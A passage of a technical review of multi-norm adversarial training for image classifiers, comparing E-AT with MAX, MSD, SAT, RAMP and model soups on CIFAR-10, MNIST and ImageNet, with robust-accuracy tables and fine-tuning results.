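### Does the argument hold for networks?

The split-budget attack of Tramèr and Boneh comes close to testing this directly, because it searches exactly the weighted averages that make up the hull. It would do no better against an affine classifier than the better of the two separate attacks. It gained about three points over that baseline on their CIFAR-10 network, so the network behaved almost as the affine argument predicts.

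Croce and Hein varied the two radii while keeping their product constant, from 16/255 for l-infinity and 6 for l1 to 4/255 and 24. Across these pairs, the hull formula gives about the same l2 radius, whereas the guarantee from the two balls alone rises from 0.13 to 0.44. If only the balls mattered, models trained with different pairs should differ in l2 robustness. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with E-AT for three epochs on each pair and measured its accuracy over a range of l2 radii, and the curves were much alike. Some of the similarity may come from the l-infinity-trained network that all the models started from, which was already fairly robust in l2.

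They also recorded which norm MAX and MSD selected during training. Both chose l-infinity most often, l1 three to four times less often, and l2 almost never, even though l2 was available for every image. This is good evidence that l2 attacks add little at these radii, and neither method assumes the conjecture.

The high l2 accuracy of the finished models does not show that the hull is the reason for their l2 robustness. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with E-AT has 66.4% robust accuracy in l2, close to the 68.7% of a model trained on l2 attacks and slightly above MAX and MSD. But a model trained only on l1 attacks has 64.9%. The l1-ball of radius 12 contains an l2-ball of radius only about 0.22, so for an affine classifier, l1 robustness alone would guarantee l2 robustness only up to that radius. Training evidently produces more l2 robustness than the geometry guarantees.

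### MNIST, where the rule predicts a shortfall

MNIST is a better test because the formula implies that E-AT should do badly there. Croce and Hein used radii of 0.3 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1. The formula gives an l2 radius of about 1.7, below the required 2. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, averaged over several runs.

| Training | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
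| SAT | 62.0 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| E-AT | 69.0 | 56.4 | 61.1 | 50.6 |
| l2 attacks only | 0.0 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| l2 attacks only, then five epochs of E-AT with larger radii | 60.6 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 56.2 |

E-AT trails SAT by 3.3 points in the union. Its weakness is in l2, as the formula predicts. It is 9.3 points behind SAT there, but level in l1 and ahead in l-infinity. E-AT's union scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs, and its best run (54.4%) came close to SAT's best (55.3%), so the l2 gap is more convincing than the union gap.

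To fix the shortfall, Croce and Hein raised the training radii to 0.33 and 14, for which the formula gives 2.16, and fine-tuned the l2-trained model. Three epochs raised its union robustness from zero to 54.6%, and five epochs to 56.2%, with a best run of 57.5%. The larger radii don't explain all of the gain, because the model was already robust in l2. When they trained from scratch with the larger radii, union robustness was lower than with the standard ones. They suspect the larger radii made the task too hard to learn from scratch.

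Even with the standard radii, E-AT did better on average than the MNIST models that Maini and colleagues had released. Of those, MSD had 48.7% union robustness, AVG 21.1% and MAX 20.3%.

### Choosing the norm for each batch

E-AT could alternate between l1 and l-infinity, or toss a coin. Croce and Hein found that this already works well for training from scratch. A short fine-tuning of an existing model leaves less time, though, and the model may be robust in one norm and almost defenceless in the other. E-AT therefore attacks more often in the norm where the model currently fails more. If e₁ and e∞ are the shares of attacked training images that the model gets wrong in each norm, the probability of an l1 attack is

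$$P(l_1) = \frac{e_1}{e_1 + e_\infty}$$

and otherwise the attack is in l-infinity. For the l-infinity-trained ResNet-18, the errors are 92.3% in l1 and 51.9% in l-infinity, so the probability of an l1 attack is 92.3/144.2, or 64%. As the model learns to resist l1 attacks, e₁ falls, and once the two errors are equal each norm gets half the batches.

The rule adds almost no computation because E-AT never runs an attack only to measure the error. After each batch, E-AT updates a running average of the error for the norm it has just used, and it resets both averages at the start of every epoch. Croce and Hein use the rule because the worst norm largely determines the error in the union.

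In training from scratch, the ResNet-18 reached 42.4% union robustness with or without the rule. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, the rule raised union robustness from 45.1% to 46.4%.

### Accuracy against cost

For the main comparison, Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from random initialization for 80 epochs, with three runs per method. Accuracies are in percent, and "clean" means accuracy on unaltered images.

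| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |

Union robustness is 1.6 points lower with E-AT than with MAX and 1.5 points lower than with MSD, but training for 80 epochs on one graphics processor takes about 3.6 hours with E-AT, compared with 6.8 for MSD and 10.4 for MAX. MAX or MSD is a better choice for someone who wants the most robust small model and has time for the longer training.

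SAT takes the same compute as E-AT, but its union robustness is 2.0 points lower. It uses a third of its batches for l2 attacks, which MAX and MSD almost never select, and this leaves fewer for l-infinity attacks. The l-infinity batches matter most because union robustness is close to l-infinity robustness for both methods. This is also why E-AT has lower union robustness than MAX despite being 4.4 points better in l1. Its l-infinity accuracy is 2.7 points lower, and higher l1 accuracy cannot make up for that in the union.

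On the WideResNet-28-10, the differences are smaller. MAX reaches 47.4% in the union, MSD 46.9%, E-AT 46.4% and SAT 45.7%. E-AT takes 921 seconds per epoch, against 2,479 for MAX, so the time saving is just as large, and E-AT scores only one point lower. Its lead over SAT shrinks to 0.7 points, about as much as SAT's results vary between runs.

Croce and Hein trained E-AT and SAT with APGD, but trained MAX, MSD and AVG with ordinary PGD, using SLIDE as the l1 attack. The comparison between E-AT and SAT is therefore a fair test of dropping the l2 attack. MAX and MSD might do better with l1-APGD, in which case E-AT would give up more accuracy for its speed than the table shows.

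## Adapting an existing robust model in a few epochs

An epoch of E-AT takes about as long as an epoch of single-norm training, but that is still slow on a large network. The WideResNet-70-16, the largest network Croce and Hein used, takes about 6,100 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, so 80 epochs would take more than five and a half days. Other groups had already trained such networks against l-infinity or l2 attacks and released them through RobustBench. Croce and Hein trained these models a little further with E-AT.

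### The procedure

The starting model is robust in one norm, and the l1 and l-infinity radii are large enough for the hull formula to cover the l2 radius. E-AT then runs for three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one on ImageNet. The learning rate sets the size of each update. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 0.05 or 0.01, with the larger value working best for the smaller networks, and falls by a factor of ten with each new epoch. On ImageNet it usually starts at 0.01 and falls by the same factor after each third of the epoch.

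On ImageNet, Croce and Hein use five attack steps for l-infinity and 15 for l1, where good attacks are harder to find, instead of the usual ten. Some of the CIFAR-10 models were originally trained on 500,000 extra images. For these models, half of each fine-tuning batch comes from the extra images, so three epochs use at most 150,000 of them.

For the final test, Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images in all three norms. They used only the two versions of APGD instead of the full AutoAttack because the models are large and each has to be tested in every norm. They had found earlier that these two attacks measure the robustness of adversarially trained models accurately enough.

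### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, before and after three epochs of E-AT.

| Starting model | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, l-infinity | 50.9 → 46.0 | 59.4 → 70.1 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16, l-infinity | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
| ResNet-50, l2 | 29.7 → 43.1 | 70.3 → 70.8 | 27.0 → 50.2 | 23.0 → 41.7 |
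| WideResNet-70-16, l2 | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |
| ResNet-18, l1 | 22.0 → 40.3 | 64.8 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 55.7 | 22.0 → 40.1 |

The l-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 reached 51.2% union robustness, the highest figure reported at the time, but lost 11.3 points of l-infinity accuracy. Much of the result comes from the network's size and the extra data, since the best WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch without extra data reached 47.4%.

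The comparison is cleaner for the ResNet-18. Three epochs of E-AT starting from the l-infinity-trained version gave 42.2% union robustness on average over five runs, compared with 42.4% for 80 epochs of E-AT from scratch. The three epochs take eight minutes, while the 80 epochs take 3.6 hours. But training the l-infinity model takes nearly as long as the 80 epochs of E-AT, so the method saves time only if a suitable model already exists.

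E-AT also trails the methods that need more compute by less in fine-tuning. Starting from the same l-infinity-trained ResNet-18, MSD reached 42.6%, MAX 42.2%, SAT 41.0% and AVG 40.6%. MAX was slightly ahead of E-AT when the starting model was robust in l2 (40.0% against 39.4%) or in l1 (41.5% against 40.3%). Choosing the norm adaptively made no difference to the l-infinity model's average, but added 0.5 points for the l2 model and 0.7 for the l1 model, about as much as results varied between runs.

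### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet the radii are 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. The geometric mean of 4/255 and 255 is exactly 2, so the hull argument only just covers the l2 radius. DeiT-S and XCiT-S in the table are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The two l-infinity-trained ResNet-50s come from different groups.

| Starting model | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
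|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, l-infinity (Engstrom) | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity (Bai) | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, l2 | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |
| DeiT-S, l-infinity | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
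| XCiT-S, l-infinity | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |

Croce and Hein knew of no earlier multi-norm results on ImageNet. XCiT-S, the best of the five models, still fails on nearly three quarters of the images in the union of the threat models, and its clean accuracy fell by 4.8 points.

One epoch of E-AT took about 13.5 hours, compared with 6 hours for l-infinity or l2 training and 20 for l1. Starting from Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50s, E-AT beat SAT in the union by 2.3 points with the l-infinity-trained model and by 2.0 with the l2-trained one. However, SAT uses l1 attacks on only a third of its batches, so at these speeds its epoch would take about 10.7 hours, and some of E-AT's lead may come from the additional l1 steps.

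### Choosing the starting model

On CIFAR-10, l-infinity robustness is the hardest of the three to obtain, and models that already have it end up with the best union scores. The l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 reaches 43.4% and the other ResNet-50 41.7%, while the l-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 reaches 51.2% and the other 49.7%. On ImageNet, l1 robustness is the hardest to obtain. The best ResNet-50 there is the l2-trained one, because it starts with 14.0% l1 accuracy while the others start with none, but it leads the better l-infinity model by only half a percentage point.

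The starting model need not come from lp training. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against changes that are small according to a learned measure of visual similarity. E-AT raised its union robustness from 27.7% to 42.3%, which is between the results for the l2-trained and l-infinity-trained ResNet-50s.

A model with no adversarial training is a poor starting point for fine-tuning. Three epochs of E-AT took such a ResNet-18 from 94.4% to 66.6% clean accuracy and gave it only 29.8% union robustness. After 15 epochs it had 76.0% clean accuracy and 40.0% union robustness, both still lower than a robust model reaches after three epochs.

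The short schedule seems to be the problem, because ordinary training is good preparation for longer adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), a small vision transformer reached 34.4% l-infinity accuracy after 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights. Starting from an ordinary trained model instead raised this to 44.3% and increased clean accuracy from 62.8% to 71.2%.

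Singh and colleagues also found that a network's design affects its robustness in norms it never trained on. The standard ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, first cuts the image into separate squares of four by four pixels. They replaced this step with two small convolutions whose windows overlap, which adds 0.1% to the number of parameters. With basic training from random weights, only against l-infinity attacks, the change barely affected l-infinity accuracy (37.1% to 37.6%) but raised l2 accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% and l1 accuracy from 8.8% to 18.6%. Singh and colleagues call the reason an open question.

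They used an l1 radius of 75, so these l1 figures are much higher than they would be at Croce and Hein's radius of 255. An l-infinity-trained XCiT-S scored 22.7% in l1 at radius 75. The XCiT-S in the table above, whose l-infinity accuracy is within 0.1 points of that model's, scored 2.7% at radius 255.

### How many epochs are enough

Most of the gain comes in the first epoch. On CIFAR-10, the l-infinity-trained ResNet-50's union robustness rose from 5.0% to 42.8% in one epoch, and two more epochs added 0.6 points. The second and third epochs added 2.0 points for the l2-trained ResNet-50 and 2.5 for the l1-trained ResNet-18.

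Croce and Hein also fine-tuned the l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 for longer. Union robustness was 41.2% after three epochs, 43.1% after five and 43.2% after 15. The three-epoch run was one percentage point below the 42.2% average over five such runs, so the benefit of longer training is probably smaller than it looks. Clean accuracy improved more steadily, from 82.3% after three epochs to 84.6% after 15, which is higher than the 83.7% the model started with. On ImageNet, fine-tuning for three epochs instead of one raised the l2-trained ResNet-50's union robustness from 23.1% to 23.7%.

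### Switching from one norm to another

Short fine-tuning can also increase robustness in one norm while reducing it in another. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the l-infinity WideResNet-70-16 for three epochs on l1 attacks alone. Its l1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, while its l-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. The previous best l1 accuracy was 60.3%, although that came from a ResNet-18 trained without extra data. Three epochs on l2 attacks gave an l2 accuracy of 80.0%, close to the 81.7% of the same architecture fully trained for l2.

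l-infinity robustness is harder to acquire this way. The l2-trained WideResNet-70-16 reached 58.5% in l-infinity after three epochs, 7.1 points less than the network fully trained for it. The l1-trained ResNet-18 reached 44.2%, against 48.1% for full training. This fits the finding that l-infinity models make the best starting point on CIFAR-10, since they already have the robustness that a few epochs supply least well.

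On ImageNet, one epoch of l1 training raised XCiT-S's robust accuracy in l1 from 2.7% to 33.9%, which is 5.5 points higher than with E-AT. It also reduced robust accuracy in l-infinity from 41.7% to 25.2% and clean accuracy from 72.8% to 65.8%.

In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) combined such single-norm models into model soups. A model soup is one network whose parameters are weighted averages of those of several others. If a parameter is 0.50 in an l-infinity model and 0.70 in an l1 model, its value in a soup with 60% of the first and 40% of the second is 0.58. The networks' parameters must correspond for averaging to work, so all the models in a soup are fine-tuned from the same robust model. A soup runs as fast as a single network, and changing its proportions requires no further training.

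On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues took a WideResNet-28-10 trained for l-infinity robustness and fine-tuned it for ten epochs in l1 and, separately, in l2. They then mixed the three models, varying each model's share in steps of 20%. Shifting the share from the l-infinity model to the l1 model gradually raised l1 robustness and lowered l-infinity robustness. The mixture with the best union score contained only those two models, which supports E-AT's omission of l2 attacks with evidence from a quite different method.

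The best soup had a union robustness of 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for a model fine-tuned with MAX. Soups are useful for someone who wants to adjust the balance between norms after training, but joint training gives better union robustness. Unexpectedly, a mixture of 90% l-infinity model and 10% l2 model was slightly more robust in l-infinity than the l-infinity model alone.

### Keeping more of the l-infinity robustness

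The union score on CIFAR-10 depends mostly on l-infinity accuracy, so an obvious way to improve it is to recover the 11.3 points that the WideResNet-70-16 lost under E-AT. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, observed that a model loses much of its l-infinity robustness within the first epoch of E-AT. Their method attacks every image in both l-infinity and l1 and trains on whichever result has the higher loss. For images that the model still classifies correctly under the l-infinity attack, it also penalizes differences between the class probabilities under the two attacks, so that the model learns to match its l1 predictions to its l-infinity predictions.

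The table compares union robustness, in percent, after fine-tuning the same l-infinity-trained models at the same radii. Jiang and Singh reran E-AT and tested with AutoAttack on the full test sets.

| Starting model | E-AT, 2022 result | E-AT, 2024 rerun | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | 48.7 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | 50.1 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
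| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 21.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 26.7 | 23.4 | 29.1 |

The rerun confirms Croce and Hein's main CIFAR-10 result under a stricter test. RAMP beats E-AT in the rerun on every model, but on the two ResNet-50s it does no better than E-AT did in 2022. The stricter test may explain part of this. On ImageNet, Jiang and Singh also used smaller batches and lower learning rates than Croce and Hein, which may have hurt their E-AT results. RAMP's gains on the three WideResNets are more convincing because it beats both sets of E-AT figures.

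On the WideResNet-70-16, RAMP scored 1.7 points higher than the rerun, although their l-infinity accuracies were almost the same, at 54.7% and 54.4%, and RAMP's l1 accuracy was 0.1 points lower. The gain must therefore come mainly from greater overlap between the images classified correctly under each attack, which the penalty encourages. An epoch took 7,258 seconds with RAMP, 3,486 with E-AT and 10,330 with MAX.

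Jiang and Singh also tested E-AT outside the conditions it was designed for. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with the usual l-infinity and l1 radii but an l2 radius of 1.5, far more than the hull formula covers. Accuracy in the union was 31.5% for E-AT, 36.6% for MAX and 36.9% for RAMP. E-AT's l2 accuracy was also 31.5%, so its lack of l2 attacks accounts for the whole shortfall. MAX did nearly as well as RAMP, which suggests that attacking in the right norms matters more at this radius than RAMP's penalty does.

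At an l2 radius of 1.0, which is also outside the range the formula covers, E-AT's union score was 40.2%, almost the same as the 40.4% at 0.75. Its l2 accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, but its l-infinity accuracy was lower, at 41.0%. Going outside the formula's range therefore has little effect on the union score until l2 becomes the norm with the lowest accuracy.

*S2O* penalizes correlations between the network's weights instead of changing the choice of attacks. In theory, this penalty tightens an upper bound on the model's error under attack. It works with other adversarial training methods, and the experiments include tests in several lp norms.

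### Attacks outside the lp family

Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10s, apparently those trained from scratch, against eight attacks not used in their training. Three change few pixels: any 18 pixels in the image, a five-by-five patch, or a one-pixel-wide frame. The other five add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern, warp the image, or alter its JPEG compression, with the attacker searching for the most damaging version of each. They also measured accuracy under common corruptions such as blur and noise, which are not optimized against the model.

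| Training | Average over the eight attacks | Withstood all eight | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| l-infinity | 30.5 | 2.0 | 72.6 |
| l2 | 29.6 | 4.5 | 79.2 |
| l1 | 34.9 | 8.6 | 75.0 |
| MAX | 39.7 | 15.3 | 71.3 |
| E-AT | 40.4 | 15.9 | 71.3 |

E-AT's 15.9% is nearly twice the best single-norm result, and with 1,000 test images the difference is too large to be chance. It is also higher than the 8.0% for the ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues trained specifically to generalize to unseen attacks. Still, at least one of the eight attacks succeeds against the E-AT model on 84% of the images. Training for several norms gave no benefit under common corruptions, where the l2-trained model did best.

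The size of the advantage depends on which attacks the test includes and how strong they are. Jiang and Singh ran a similar test on the same architecture, but left out the patches and frames, allowed nine changed pixels instead of 18 and halved the strength of the JPEG attack. E-AT scored 21.9% against all the attacks together, only 2.8 points more than an l-infinity-trained model. RAMP reached 26.1% and MAX 24.4%. In Croce and Hein's test, the l-infinity model was the worst of the three single-norm models, partly because the stronger JPEG attack left it with 5.1% accuracy.

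Model soups are another way to handle unfamiliar images when some labelled examples are available. Croce and colleagues mixed an ordinary ImageNet model with l-infinity, l2 and l1 models, choosing the proportions separately for each of eight test sets, which included sketches, artistic renderings and corrupted photographs. When they used 1,000 labelled images per set to choose the proportions, the soups averaged 64.2% accuracy, against 60.1% for AdvProp, the best single-network method in the comparison. About 100 images were enough to find a good mixture. A single soup for all eight sets averaged only 59.5%, so the advantage came from adjusting the mixture to each set.
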